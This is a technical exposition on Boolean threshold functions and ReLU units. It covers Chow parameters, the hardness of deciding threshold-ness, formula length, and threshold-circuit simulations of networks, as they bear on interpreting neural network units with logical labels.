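Lists of two true points and two false points are enough to show that a function is not a threshold function, provided it is monotone (every input pushes upwards) and has at most eight inputs. Freixas and colleagues checked the eight-input case by exhaustive enumeration, counting functions that differ only in the names of their inputs as one. Among the functions with a strength order, they found 2,730,164 threshold functions, and two true and two false points ruled out each of the other 13,445,024. With nine inputs, two points on each side are not always enough. Gvozdeva and Slinko (2009), in *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games*, chose weights under which eight input combinations tie at the cutoff, then made four of them true and four false. The shortest lists that rule out the resulting function have four points each. They also prove that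 lists of length (n + 1)·nⁿᐟ² suffice for any monotone function of n inputs, but this is far too long for a search by hand.

Both halves of the proof work for any finite set of inputs, so the test also applies when some combinations never occur. Suppose that a text is never both French and Spanish, and never about both law and medicine. Then the unit

ReLU(French + Spanish + law + medicine − 1.5)

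fires exactly on "(French OR Spanish) AND (law OR medicine)", although this is one of the three impossible shapes above. The combinations that would expose it, such as French with Spanish, have dropped out. "(French AND law) OR (Spanish AND medicine)" remains impossible. French law and Spanish medicine are true points, French medicine and Spanish law are false points, and both pairs contain each feature once. A single unit can respond to a language and a topic occurring together, but it cannot check that they are paired correctly.

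With 1-sparse inputs, a unit can have any firing pattern. The bias determines whether the unit fires when no feature is active, and each feature's weight can then be chosen separately to determine whether it fires when only that feature is active. A pattern observed only on inputs with one active feature is therefore no evidence about how the features combine.

### How rare threshold functions are

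*Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives exact counts for small numbers of inputs.

| Inputs | Boolean functions | Threshold functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.0022% |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 15,028,134 | about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ % |

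The share of Boolean functions that a single unit can match falls sharply as the number of inputs grows, because each extra input doubles the number of rows in the truth table, which squares the number of Boolean functions, but gives the unit only one more weight.

A geometric argument makes this precise. A unit with n inputs has n weights and a bias, so it corresponds to a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions. For each row of the truth table, the units whose pre-activation is exactly zero on that row form a hyperplane through this space. Two units on the same side of every hyperplane have the same firing pattern, so the threshold functions correspond to the regions into which the 2ⁿ hyperplanes cut the space. Since all the hyperplanes pass through the origin, there are at most

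2 × [C(2ⁿ − 1, 0) + C(2ⁿ − 1, 1) + … + C(2ⁿ − 1, n)]

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. For two inputs this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which is exactly right. For three inputs it is 128, somewhat more than the true 104, because the hyperplanes meet in special positions that produce fewer regions.

The bound dates from the early 1960s, but the proof that it is close to the true count for large n came much later. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, proved that the number of threshold functions approaches 2·C(2ⁿ − 1, n). Specifying one threshold function therefore takes about n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits, compared with 2ⁿ bits for an arbitrary Boolean function. For nine inputs, the exact count gives 57 bits, compared with 512.

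These shares treat every truth table as equally likely, and the formulas people write are not a random sample of truth tables. Any formula built by attaching one new literal at a time, with AND or OR, is a threshold function. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, calls these functions linear read-once. An example is "a AND (b OR (c AND NOT d))". One can find its weights from the inside out:

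- "c AND NOT d" is c − d > 0.5.
- Adding "b OR" gives 2b + c − d > 0.5, since b's weight of 2 passes the cutoff even when d is on.
- Adding "a AND" gives 3a + 2b + c − d > 3.5, since the other inputs can contribute at most 3 and so cannot reach the cutoff without a.

Most short labels like "on A or B, but not C" have this form. Labels that join two groups of features, each with its own AND or OR, are suspect.

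### Deciding whether a unit could match a formula

When a formula is not obviously of either kind, linear programming determines which it is. This standard method finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, or shows that none exist. The unknowns are the n weights and the bias. The pre-activation must be at least 1 for each true row and at most 0 for each false row. Requiring at least 1 instead of more than 0 rules out no formulas, because multiplying a working unit's weights and bias by a large enough constant meets the stronger condition.

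For XOR, the conditions for the two true rows add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 2 and those for the two false rows to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so there is no solution. This contradiction uses each row once, and the rows are the same two true and two false points that appear in the table of sums. Anthony points out that the two tests are dual in general. Either the program finds weights, or some combination of rows proves that none exist. The multiples in that combination give the number of times each point appears in the lists.

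The running time is polynomial in the number of rows, but the number of rows doubles with every input. Ten inputs give 1,024 rows, which is easy to handle, and twenty give about a million. For larger formulas, it would be better to work from the formula directly. According to *Linear separation of connected dominating sets in graphs* (2016), this is possible in polynomial time if the formula has no negations and lists every minimal set of inputs that makes it true. The method finds the maximal sets of inputs that leave the formula false, then uses linear programming to compare them with the minimal true sets. Whether a fast method exists that avoids linear programming is an open problem.

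For an arbitrary DNF, Hegedüs and Megiddo (1996), in *On the geometric separability of Boolean functions*, proved that the question is co-NP-complete. This means that a "no" answer always has a short proof, but that a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has one. A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take any DNF φ, add two new inputs, and form

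φ OR (y₁ AND NOT y₂) OR (NOT y₁ AND y₂).

If φ is always true, so is the whole formula, and a constant is a threshold function. If some input makes φ false, fixing φ's variables to those values leaves the XOR of y₁ and y₂, which is not a threshold function. Fixing some inputs of a threshold function always leaves a threshold function, because their weighted values are added to the bias, so the whole formula cannot be one either. A fast test for threshold functions could therefore be used to check quickly whether φ is always true, which is a co-NP-complete problem.

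This hardness matters little for a label with five or ten letters, because a computer can write out its full truth table. The difficulty is more serious with two units, because deciding whether two hyperplanes can separate two sets of points is NP-complete even when the points are listed, as Megiddo (1988) proved in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability*.

### Many weights, one pattern

Each region of the weight space contains infinitely many units with the same firing pattern, and they can look very different. The example unit, ReLU(1.0a + 0.8b − 1.2c − 0.5), fires when at least two of a, b and not-c are true. So does

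ReLU(100a + 100b − c − 99.5).

In this unit, c has a hundredth of the weight of a or b, but it can still determine whether the unit fires. If only a is on, the pre-activation is 0.5, and turning c on lowers it to −0.5. The literals a, b and NOT c are interchangeable in the firing pattern. A researcher reading the weights would probably miss this, discard c as noise and write "a OR b".

Conversely, a large weight can have no effect on firing. Lowering the example unit's bias while keeping its weights fixed gives four different formulas.

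| Bias | When the unit fires |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | at least two of a, b, not-c |
| −0.7 | (a OR b) AND NOT c |
| −0.9 | a AND NOT c |
| −1.1 | a AND b AND NOT c |

At a bias of −0.9, input b has a weight of 0.8 but doesn't affect whether the unit fires. With the same weight and a bias of −1.1, the unit cannot fire without b. So the weights alone aren't enough to tell which inputs affect firing, and their ratios are an even poorer guide to how much each input matters.

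If one literal is strictly stronger than another in a firing pattern, its weight has the larger magnitude in every unit with that pattern. But two equally strong literals can also have weights of different magnitudes, as they do at a bias of −0.5.

The regions also show how a pattern changes when the weights change slightly. Anthony calls a row essential if changing the function's value on that row alone gives another threshold function, and proves that the essential rows correspond exactly to the flat faces of the region. The example unit's six essential rows are those where one or two of the literals a, b and not-c are true. The row with a, b and c all on is the closest to flipping because its pre-activation is only 0.1. Lowering the bias from −0.5 to −0.7 flips only that row.

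Anthony also proves that, if a function is known to be a threshold function, its essential rows are the smallest set that determines the rest of the table. There are at most 2n of them on average, and Xie shows that the average approaches 2n as n grows. A few rows can therefore in principle determine a table of 2ⁿ, provided they include every essential row. In the example unit's table, the row with all three features on is essential, so the other seven rows don't determine its value. Espresso filled in that row incorrectly and produced "(a OR b) AND NOT c". This is also a threshold function, so knowing that the formula described a single ReLU unit would not have corrected the error.

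Chow proved in 1961 that a threshold function's Chow parameters, which are averages over its firing pattern, identify it uniquely, as recounted in *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* (De, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2012). Unlike the weights, these parameters are the same for every unit in a region.

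## What do Chow parameters reveal about a unit?

Chow parameters describe a unit by how its firing relates, on average, to each of its inputs. To compute them, write 1 for a feature that is on and −1 for one that is off, and let f(x) be 1 if the unit fires on input x and −1 if it stays silent. A unit with n inputs has n + 1 parameters:

f̂(0) = average of f(x)

f̂(i) = average of f(x)·xᵢ, for i = 1, …, n

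The averages weight all 2ⁿ input combinations equally, so f̂(0) is the share of combinations on which the unit fires minus the share on which it doesn't. The parameter f̂(i) is the share on which the unit's state matches input i's (the unit fires and the input is on, or the unit doesn't fire and the input is off) minus the share on which they differ.

The example unit, ReLU(1.0a + 0.8b − 1.2c − 0.5), fires on four of its eight rows, so f̂(0) = 0. Its firing agrees with a on six rows and disagrees on two, so the Chow parameter for a is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. The same count gives 1/2 for b and −1/2 for c. These parameters have equal magnitude, which matches the firing pattern "at least two of a, b, not-c", where all three inputs are equally important. The weights alone would suggest that c matters most and b least.

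### Influence and voting power

The influence of an input is the probability that flipping it alone changes whether the unit fires. For a threshold function, this equals the absolute value of the input's Chow parameter. The reason is clear if the input combinations are grouped into pairs that differ only in input i. If the unit's output is the same for both members of a pair, the two products cancel and the pair contributes nothing to f̂(i). Otherwise the pair contributes fully, and always with the same sign, because turning input i on always moves the weighted sum in the same direction. In the example unit, flipping a changes the output exactly when b and c are both on or both off, which is half the time.

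Voting theorists call the same quantity the Banzhaf index and use it to measure each voter's power. *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (Bennett, De and colleagues, 2020) describes three voters with 49, 49 and 2 votes, where a proposal needs 51. Any two of them can pass it and none can do so alone, so they have equal power. The paper also gives a real case from 1957, when the six members of the European Economic Community had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes and a decision needed 12. Luxembourg, with one vote, had no power because the other members' votes always added up to an even number and so could never be exactly one short of 12.

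Adding the parameters to the earlier table of biases shows the same effect in the example unit.

| Bias | When the unit fires | f̂(0) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | at least two of a, b, not-c | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| −0.7 | (a OR b) AND NOT c | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 |
| −0.9 | a AND NOT c | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| −1.1 | a AND b AND NOT c | −3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

At a bias of −0.9, b has a parameter of 0, so like Luxembourg's vote, it never changes whether the unit is active. At −0.7, c has three times the influence of a or b, although its weight is only 1.2 times that of a.

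### Why no other function has the same parameters

Chow's theorem, that no other Boolean function shares a threshold function's parameters, has a short proof. Let L(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ be the unit's pre-activation, rewritten for ±1 inputs. For the example unit, this is 0.5a + 0.4b − 0.6c − 0.2. If L is exactly zero on some row, lower w₀ slightly, which leaves the firing pattern unchanged. Then f(x) is the sign of L(x), and for any function g with values 1 and −1,

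L(x)·g(x) ≤ |L(x)| = L(x)·f(x),

with equality only where g(x) = f(x). The average of L·g is therefore below the average of L·f unless g equals f everywhere. But the average of L·g is

w₀ĝ(0) + w₁ĝ(1) + … + wₙĝ(n),

which depends on g only through its Chow parameters. If g has the same parameters as f, the two averages are equal, so g must be f.

The proof shows that the Chow parameters of threshold functions lie at the limits of what is possible. Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden (2018), in *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem*, express these parameters as the probability of an event and its probability when input i is on. If an event happens half the time, it can happen 70% of the time when x₁ is on and 70% of the time when x₂ is on, but not 80% for both. The limit is 75%, because x₁ and x₂ are on together only a quarter of the time. The example unit reaches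 this limit for a and b.

The inequality in the proof also holds if g(x) can be any number from −1 to 1, and De and colleagues state the theorem in this wider form, so it applies to graded activations. Rescaling the example unit's output so that 0 becomes −1 and the highest output, 1.3, becomes 1 gives parameters of about −0.58, 0.31, 0.23 and −0.38. If these matched the parameters of any threshold function, the output would have to equal that function and take only two values. If the proposed formula is a threshold function, n + 1 averages are therefore enough to confirm or refute the value reading on the whole truth table.

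Ordered by graded parameter, the features are c, a, b, which is also their order by size of weight, and the two orders match in general. To see why, we can replace c with "not c" so that every weight is positive, and compare two inputs that are identical except that one has feature i on and j off, and the other has j on and i off. The output is at least as high when the feature with the larger weight is on, and the gap between the two features' parameters is proportional to the average difference in output across such pairs. The graded output therefore contains information about the weights that is missing from the firing pattern.

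A graded activation can still share its Chow parameters with other functions. On 0/1 inputs, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) outputs the number of inputs that are on. We can raise the output by 0.5 when only x₁ and x₂ are on or only x₃ is on, and lower it by 0.5 when only x₁ and x₃ are on or only x₂ is on. The output stays between 0 and 3, and all four parameters stay the same because the changes cancel in each.

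### From parameters back to weights

Chow's theorem shows that the parameters determine the firing pattern, but the proof gives no way to find the pattern. Recovering weights from parameters is called the Chow parameters problem. Engineers in the 1960s worked on it to turn truth tables into threshold gates, and published lookup tables for functions of six, seven and eight inputs. Voting theorists face the same problem when they choose vote weights to give each country a certain amount of power.

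For a small number of inputs, De and colleagues solve the problem exactly with linear programming. The unknowns are the values g(x), one between −1 and 1 for each row of the truth table, and the constraints require g to have the given parameters. By the wider form of Chow's theorem, the only solution is the truth table of the threshold function, and a second linear program finds weights for it. This takes time exponential in n, and an exact method that is fast for large n is unlikely to exist. Diakonikolas and Pavlou (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* that the exact problem lies outside the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of problems that includes NP, unless that hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt.

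An approximate method has to allow for small errors in the parameters. If two Boolean functions disagree on a share δ of inputs, the Euclidean distance between their parameters is at most 2√δ. It is harder to prove that functions with similar parameters agree on most inputs. Subtracting the two averages in the proof of Chow's theorem shows that each disagreement contributes to the difference in proportion to |L(x)|. If L is close to zero on the inputs where f and g differ, the two functions can disagree often and still have nearly the same parameters.

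In *The Chow Parameters Problem*, O'Donnell and Servedio (2011) proved the first bound that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. If the parameters are within ε of each other, the functions disagree on at most a share of inputs of order 1/√log(1/ε), up to smaller factors. This bound shrinks very slowly as ε decreases, since halving it requires raising 1/ε to about the fourth power. De and colleagues later proved a much stronger bound.

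Patterns with small whole-number weights are much easier to pin down. For "at least two of a, b, not-c", we can take L = a + b − c, which is never smaller than 1 in size on ±1 inputs. A Boolean function g then disagrees with this pattern on at most

(1.5 − ĝ(a) − ĝ(b) + ĝ(c))/2

of the inputs. If a unit's measured parameters are 0.45, 0.45 and −0.45, for example, the formula is wrong on at most 7.5% of inputs, however many other features the unit reads.

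The algorithm of O'Donnell and Servedio divides the inputs into a few with large parameters and many with small ones. The squares of the parameters add up to at most 1, so only a few can be large. For the inputs with small parameters, the algorithm uses the parameters themselves as weights, an idea that engineers had tried in the early 1960s without a proof. For the inputs with large parameters, it tries all weights on a finite grid. It also tries functions that ignore the inputs with small parameters. It then estimates each candidate's parameters by sampling and returns a candidate that matches the target. With high probability, the result disagrees with the true function on at most a fraction ε of input combinations. For a fixed ε, the running time grows like n² log² n, but it grows doubly exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

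De and colleagues replaced the search with repeated correction. Their algorithm keeps a weighted sum and clips its value to the range from −1 to 1. At each step, it estimates the Chow parameters of the clipped function, subtracts them from the given parameters, and adds half the difference to the sum's constant and weights. It stops when the parameters are close enough and outputs the sign of the sum. If the given parameters are within η of the true ones, at most 1/(2η²) corrections bring the clipped function's parameters within 6η of them. Reaching a disagreement of at most ε takes about n² · (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)) time in total, which is nearly two exponentials faster in 1/ε than the search.

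The formula "a AND b AND NOT c" shows why correction is necessary. Its Chow parameters are −3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4. Used directly as a constant and weights, they give a sum of exactly 0 on the one row where the unit should fire, so it never fires. The correction procedure, with exact averages, is as follows.

| Corrections | Constant | Weight of each literal | Sum with all three literals true | Sum with two true |
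|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.563 | 0.188 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 3 | −0.664 | 0.227 | 0.016 | −0.438 |

After the second correction, the sum falls below −1 when all three literals are false, so clipping changes the parameters. The third correction compensates, and the sum then has the right sign on all eight rows.

### Patterns that single-input averages miss

Chow's theorem applies only if at least one of the two functions is a threshold function. All three Chow parameters of XOR are 0, although flipping either input always changes the output. Switching an input on raises the output half the time and lowers it half the time, so the effects cancel. Parameters of zero therefore don't show that an unknown function ignores its inputs.

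The squared Chow parameters of every threshold function add up to at least 1/2, so a total below 1/2 shows that no single unit can have that firing pattern. This bound dates from 1994, and De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012) set out to sharpen it in *A robust Khintchine inequality, and algorithms for computing optimal constants*. XOR's total is 0, which rules it out, while the example unit's total is 3/4. A total of at least 1/2 doesn't prove that a single unit can have the pattern. For example, "(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)" has a total of 37/64, or about 0.58, but no single unit can have this firing pattern.

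The degree-d Chow parameters extend the ordinary ones to include the average of f times every product of up to d different inputs. They identify any function that is the sign of a polynomial of degree d, as ordinary Chow parameters do for a weighted sum. XOR needs only degree 2, because it is the sign of −x₁x₂. Diakonikolas and Kane (2018), in *Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs (and Algorithmic Applications)*, proved that approximate parameters are enough, with an error bound that doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n. They also gave a reconstruction algorithm whose running time grows roughly like n²ᵈ for a fixed accuracy. However, the parameters must be impractically accurate, since the inverse of the required accuracy grows like the Ackermann function, much faster than any exponential. The number of parameters also rises quickly with d. A function of 1,000 features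 has 1,001 ordinary parameters and about half a million of degree 2 or less.

### Rare features

Most of these results assume that each input is on half the time, independently of the others, but learned features are usually off. If each of the example unit's features is independently on 5% of the time, the parameters change as follows.

| Parameter | On half the time | On 5% of the time | A unit that never fires, 5% | Example unit, 5%, standardised |
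|---|---|---|---|---|
| f̂(0) | 0 | −0.81 | −1 | −0.81 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| c | −0.5 | 0.715 | 0.9 | −0.04 |

In the third column, c has a large positive parameter even though it inhibits the unit, because most of the time c is off and the unit is silent, which counts as agreement under the definition. For the same reason, a unit that never fires scores 0.9 for every feature. The last column corrects for this by subtracting each input's average and dividing by its standard deviation before multiplying, as Bennett and colleagues do for inputs that are on with probability p.

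The standardised parameters have the right signs, but their magnitudes are no longer equal across the three literals. Feature c now determines whether the unit fires on only 9.5% of inputs, those where exactly one of a and b is on. Feature a does so on 90.5% of inputs, those where b and c are both on or both off. These figures correctly describe what usually drives the unit on sparse inputs, while the parameters for inputs that are on half the time describe the literals' logical roles in the formula. A researcher who reports that c is unimportant should say whether they mean on sparse inputs or in the formula.

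Bennett and colleagues also prove that standardised parameters are roughly proportional to the weights when no weight is large compared with the rest. The example unit has too few inputs for this to apply. For larger units, the proof approximates the weighted sum by a bell curve, which is a poor fit unless many features are on at once.

Sampling makes rare features harder to study. The example unit's exact pattern and "(a OR b) AND NOT c" differ only when all three features are on, which happens once in 8,000 inputs if each is on 5% of the time. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 29% chance of containing no such input, in which case every estimated parameter is identical for the two formulas. If each feature is on 1% of the time, all three are on once in a million inputs. Units with many inputs need large samples even without rare features. For a unit with 10,000 inputs, Hoeffding's inequality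 gives a sample size of about 26 million to estimate all the parameters to within a total distance of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

### Correlated features

The proof of Chow's theorem doesn't assume that inputs are independent or equally likely. If we measure both functions' parameters on the same distribution, equal parameters still imply that the functions agree on every input that occurs. However, the parameters no longer measure influence. A unit that depends only on "the text is French" will have a nonzero standardised parameter for "the text mentions Paris" if the two features tend to occur together, even though the unit's weight on "the text mentions Paris" is zero.

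When features are correlated, we also can't recover the pattern from the parameters without knowing how the features occur together. In the table below, each unit receives only the four inputs in its row, equally often.

| Firing pattern | Fires on | Silent on |
|---|---|---|
| c OR (a AND b) | a and b; c alone | a alone; b alone |
| c OR (b AND NOT a) | a and c; b alone | a and b; nothing on |

Both units fire half the time. In both rows, a and b are each on in half of the firing cases and half of the silent ones, while c is on in half of the firing cases and none of the silent ones. The two units therefore have the same Chow parameters, although a helps the first unit to fire and blocks the second. O'Donnell and Servedio note that this is why nobody can learn threshold functions on arbitrary distributions from examples that each show only one feature.

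Interpretability researchers can usually observe much more than that. If a formula's letters are the transcoder features that feed a unit, the unit's weights are already known and don't need to be reconstructed. If the letters are human labels such as "French" or "law", the weights are unknown, but a researcher can record all the labels for each input along with whether the unit fires, then count the inputs on which a proposed formula is wrong. This count shows the mistake in the table above, where "c OR (a AND b)" is wrong about the second unit on two of its four inputs.

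## How long does the formula get, for one unit and for a network?

A formula can match a unit on every input and still be too long to read. For example, a unit with 21 equal weights might fire when at least 11 of its inputs are on. That rule is short, but writing it as a DNF, the OR of ANDs that Espresso produces, takes 352,716 terms.

No simplification program can avoid this. When exactly 11 features are on, some AND in the formula must be true. If that AND left out one of the 11, it would stay true after that feature was turned off, even though the unit is silent with only 10 on. So the AND must contain all 11 features, which makes it false on every other input with exactly 11 on. There are 352,716 such inputs, and each needs its own AND.

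Extra layers make the formula much shorter. Suppose we split the 21 inputs into three blocks of seven. At least 11 inputs are active if and only if the blocks contain at least t₁, t₂ and t₃ active inputs, respectively, for some choice of three numbers that add up to 11. There are 48 ways to choose the numbers, so the formula becomes an OR of 48 cases. Each case is an AND of ORs, because "at least four of these seven" means that every group of four inputs in the block contains an active one. If the cases share their ORs, the whole circuit has 409 gates.

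It is shorter because each part can accept more of the 352,716 inputs while still rejecting every input with fewer features on. An AND of literals accepts one of the 352,716, whereas the case that requires 4, 4 and 3 active features in the three blocks accepts 42,875. *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (2026) treats how many inputs a part can accept under this constraint as a central question for three-layer circuits.

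Johan Håstad proved in 1989 that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with d layers needs at least about 2 to the power n^(1/(d−1)) gates to compute the majority of n inputs, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Li and Zhong (2026) report in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* that Lecomte and Ramakrishnan have now found circuits that match this bound, for majority and for every other function that depends only on how many inputs are on. With three layers, the exponent therefore grows like √n, whereas a single threshold gate computes the majority for any n.

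### When the weights are the long part

If we write the unit as a weighted sum, the length can reappear in the weights. An example is the nested formula

x₂₁ AND (x₂₀ OR (x₁₉ AND (x₁₈ OR … (x₃ AND (x₂ OR x₁)))))

The formula has 21 letters, and its DNF has only 11 terms, but it needs large weights. It is true when only x₂₁ and x₂₀ are on and false when only x₂₁ is off, so the weight of x₂₁ must exceed the combined weights of x₁₉ to x₁. The same comparison applies at every level, so the smallest whole-number weights are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to 10,946 for x₂₁. Majority on 21 inputs is the reverse, with 352,716 DNF terms and weights that are all 1.

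According to De and colleagues, Håstad showed in 1994 that some threshold functions of n inputs need whole-number weights as large as the general upper bound, 2 to the order of n log n.

Changing the notation would not give most threshold functions short formulas, because there are far more functions than short formulas. By Xie's count, specifying a typical threshold function of 100 inputs takes about 9,500 bits, or 95 bits per input. A label that joins five of the 100 features with AND, OR and NOT takes fewer than 60 bits, so only a tiny fraction of these functions can have such a label.

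Weights can be much smaller if the formula is allowed to be wrong on a few inputs. In the nested formula, x₁ to x₁₄ matter only when each of the seven outer inputs has the one value that leaves the output undecided, which happens on one input in 128. Replacing everything inside x₁₅ with "true" gives a formula with seven letters and a largest weight of 13, and it is wrong on about 0.26% of inputs.

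De and colleagues prove that something like this is always possible. For every threshold function of n inputs and every error ε, another threshold function disagrees with it on at most a share ε of inputs and has whole-number weights of at most

√n · (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)).

If a fixed error is allowed, the weights grow only like √n, whereas an exact match can require weights that grow faster than any exponential. The √n rate cannot be improved, because some functions require weights of order √n even for an approximation.

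This theorem counts all input combinations equally, which is a poor fit for sparse features. Only 1,562 (0.07%) of the 2,097,152 combinations of 21 inputs have three or fewer features on, so an approximation with an error of 0.1% could be wrong on all 1,562. The shortened nested formula is correct on these combinations because the inner inputs matter only when x₂₁, x₁₉, x₁₇ and x₁₅ are all on.

### How many terms sparse inputs leave

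On s-sparse inputs, an AND with more than s plain variables is never true, so the formula can omit it. An AND with exactly s plain variables needs no NOTs, because no other variable can be on when those s are. For example, the majority of 21 inputs is always false if at most ten are ever on.

Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs and a bias of −1, with a weight of 0.8 on each of ten strong inputs and 0.3 on each of the 990 weak ones. It fires when one strong input and any other input are on, or when four weak inputs are on. Three weak inputs add up to only 0.9, which doesn't overcome the bias.

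| Most features on at once | Terms in the shortest DNF for firing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 9,945 |
| 4 | about 40 billion |

When at most three features are on, the 9,945 terms can be summarized by the rule "a strong feature and at least one other". Four weak features together can also activate the unit without a strong one, and listing the combinations that do this takes 40 billion terms.

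The short rule's usefulness depends on how many features are on together, and several can be on together even when each one is rare. If each feature is independently on one time in a thousand, four or more weak features are on together in about 1.8% of inputs, while a strong feature and another one are on together in only 0.6%. The short rule therefore misses most of the unit's firing. If each feature is on one time in ten thousand, it misses only about 4%.

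### From ReLU layers to threshold circuits

In a network, units feed into each other. Complexity theorists study this with threshold circuits, whose gates compute threshold functions and output only 0 or 1. TC0 is the class of functions these circuits can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs. Whether ReLU networks fit into this class depends on whether such gates can reproduce the graded outputs of ReLU units.

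For a single unit on 0/1 inputs, they can. Write [φ] for 1 if the formula φ is true and 0 otherwise. The example unit, ReLU(1.0a + 0.8b − 1.2c − 0.5), then equals

0.1·[at least two of a, b, not-c] + 0.2·[(a OR b) AND NOT c] + 0.2·[a AND NOT c] + 0.8·[a AND b AND NOT c].

No single formula gives the example unit's values, but the weighted sum of the four formulas does. When only a is on, the first three formulas are true and the sum is 0.5. When a and b are on, all four are true and the sum is 1.3. These are the same four formulas that the unit's firing matched as its bias fell from −0.5 to −1.1. Lowering the bias raises the level that the weighted inputs must pass, and the output rises by one step at each level.

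The same method works for any unit whose pre-activation z is a whole number, since

ReLU(z) = [z ≥ 1] + [z ≥ 2] + [z ≥ 3] + …

up to the largest value that z can take. The next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs anyway, so it can add up the steps itself and the circuit needs no extra layers. It does need many more gates. In a network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 units per layer and whole-number weights of up to 10, a first-layer unit may need 10,000 steps and a second-layer unit 100 million.

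This is still polynomial growth if the number of layers is fixed and the weights are bounded by a polynomial. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Wolfgang Maass and others proved in the 1990s that threshold circuits can simulate constant-depth ReLU networks with a polynomial increase in size. It also gives a bound for networks of sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. To simulate a network of s such units in d layers with weights up to W, a threshold circuit needs about (Ws)^d/ε gates, where ε is the gap between the network's outputs for "true" and "false".

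Very large weights would make the staircase too long, but a threshold circuit can do the arithmetic in binary instead. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add or multiply long lists of numbers, so they can compute the binary digits of a unit's weighted sum, check its sign, and output either those digits or zero.

This second method also covers transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each consisting of sums, products, exponentials and divisions. If the number of digits in each activation grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length, constant-depth threshold circuits can carry out these operations. A single pass through a limited-precision transformer can therefore compute only functions in TC0. This limit doesn't apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps, because each new word goes through the whole network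 again. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that some natural tasks lie outside TC0, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

### Why a threshold formula may not be readable

These proofs convert transformers into threshold circuits, but the circuits are usually much larger than the networks they replace, and their parts are no easier to interpret. A typical gate in the staircase construction checks something researchers rarely care about, such as whether a unit's pre-activation is at least 4,217.

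The binary construction matches the network's output but not its mechanism. Many of its gates compute carries in long additions, and nothing in the original network corresponds to a carry. A researcher who changed one of these gates would learn nothing about the effect of changing a unit in the network.

Even a short formula can fail to show how a network computes its output. "An odd number of the inputs are on" correctly describes both a network that counts its active inputs and checks whether the count is odd, and one that combines the inputs in pairs with XOR and then combines the results. The two networks have identical outputs, but changing an intermediate value would distinguish them.

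Membership in TC0 also concerns how circuits grow as inputs get longer, so it doesn't limit how complicated the circuit for one particular network can be.

Even when a small circuit exists, finding it may also be infeasible. Krishnan and Mossel point to pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some of these are in TC0, so a small threshold circuit can produce outputs in which no efficient method finds any pattern. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can look inside the network, but a formula fitted only to inputs and outputs can miss a simple rule entirely.

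### What graded signals save

Converting a network into threshold gates can also hide what its graded signals were doing. Parity, the function that is true when an odd number of inputs are on, is a good example. As a DNF, the parity of 21 inputs needs 1,048,576 terms. With s for the number of active inputs, ReLU units can compute it as

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − …

which zigzags between 0 and 1 as s increases. This takes 21 units. If each reads all 21 inputs, the network has 462 connections, or wires. If one unit first computes s and passes it on, each of the 21 units needs only one input wire, and the total falls to 63.

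Because a threshold gate cannot pass on a count, threshold circuits of constant depth need a number of wires that grows faster than n to compute the parity of n inputs, as Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in the 1990s. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* proves that three layers of sigmoid units need only a number of wires proportional to n, by the same method of sending the count through one unit. The construction uses moderate weights and leaves a clear gap between the outputs for true and false, so it does not depend on unlimited precision. The unit that carries the count fires when at least one input is on, so a reading based only on when it fires would be OR, which omits the count that later units use.

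Other savings depend on encoding much more information in one number. The selection function takes n bits and an address, and returns the bit at that address. Pascal Koiran showed in 1996 that ReLU networks can compute it with about √n units, while threshold circuits need at least about n/log n gates. For a million bits, that is roughly 1,000 units versus 50,000 gates, ignoring constant factors.

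One way to reach √n is to arrange the bits in √n rows and treat each row as a binary fraction R between 0 and 1. For each row, a unit computes ReLU(R − m), where m is the number of address bits that do not match that row. If m is 0, the unit outputs R. Otherwise it outputs 0, because R is less than 1. Later units extract the bits of R one at a time and return the one at the requested address. The row unit fires exactly when "the address matches and the row contains at least one 1", but this formula omits the row's contents, which the later units need. With a million bits, the unit's output has about 1,000 binary digits, many more than trained networks use.

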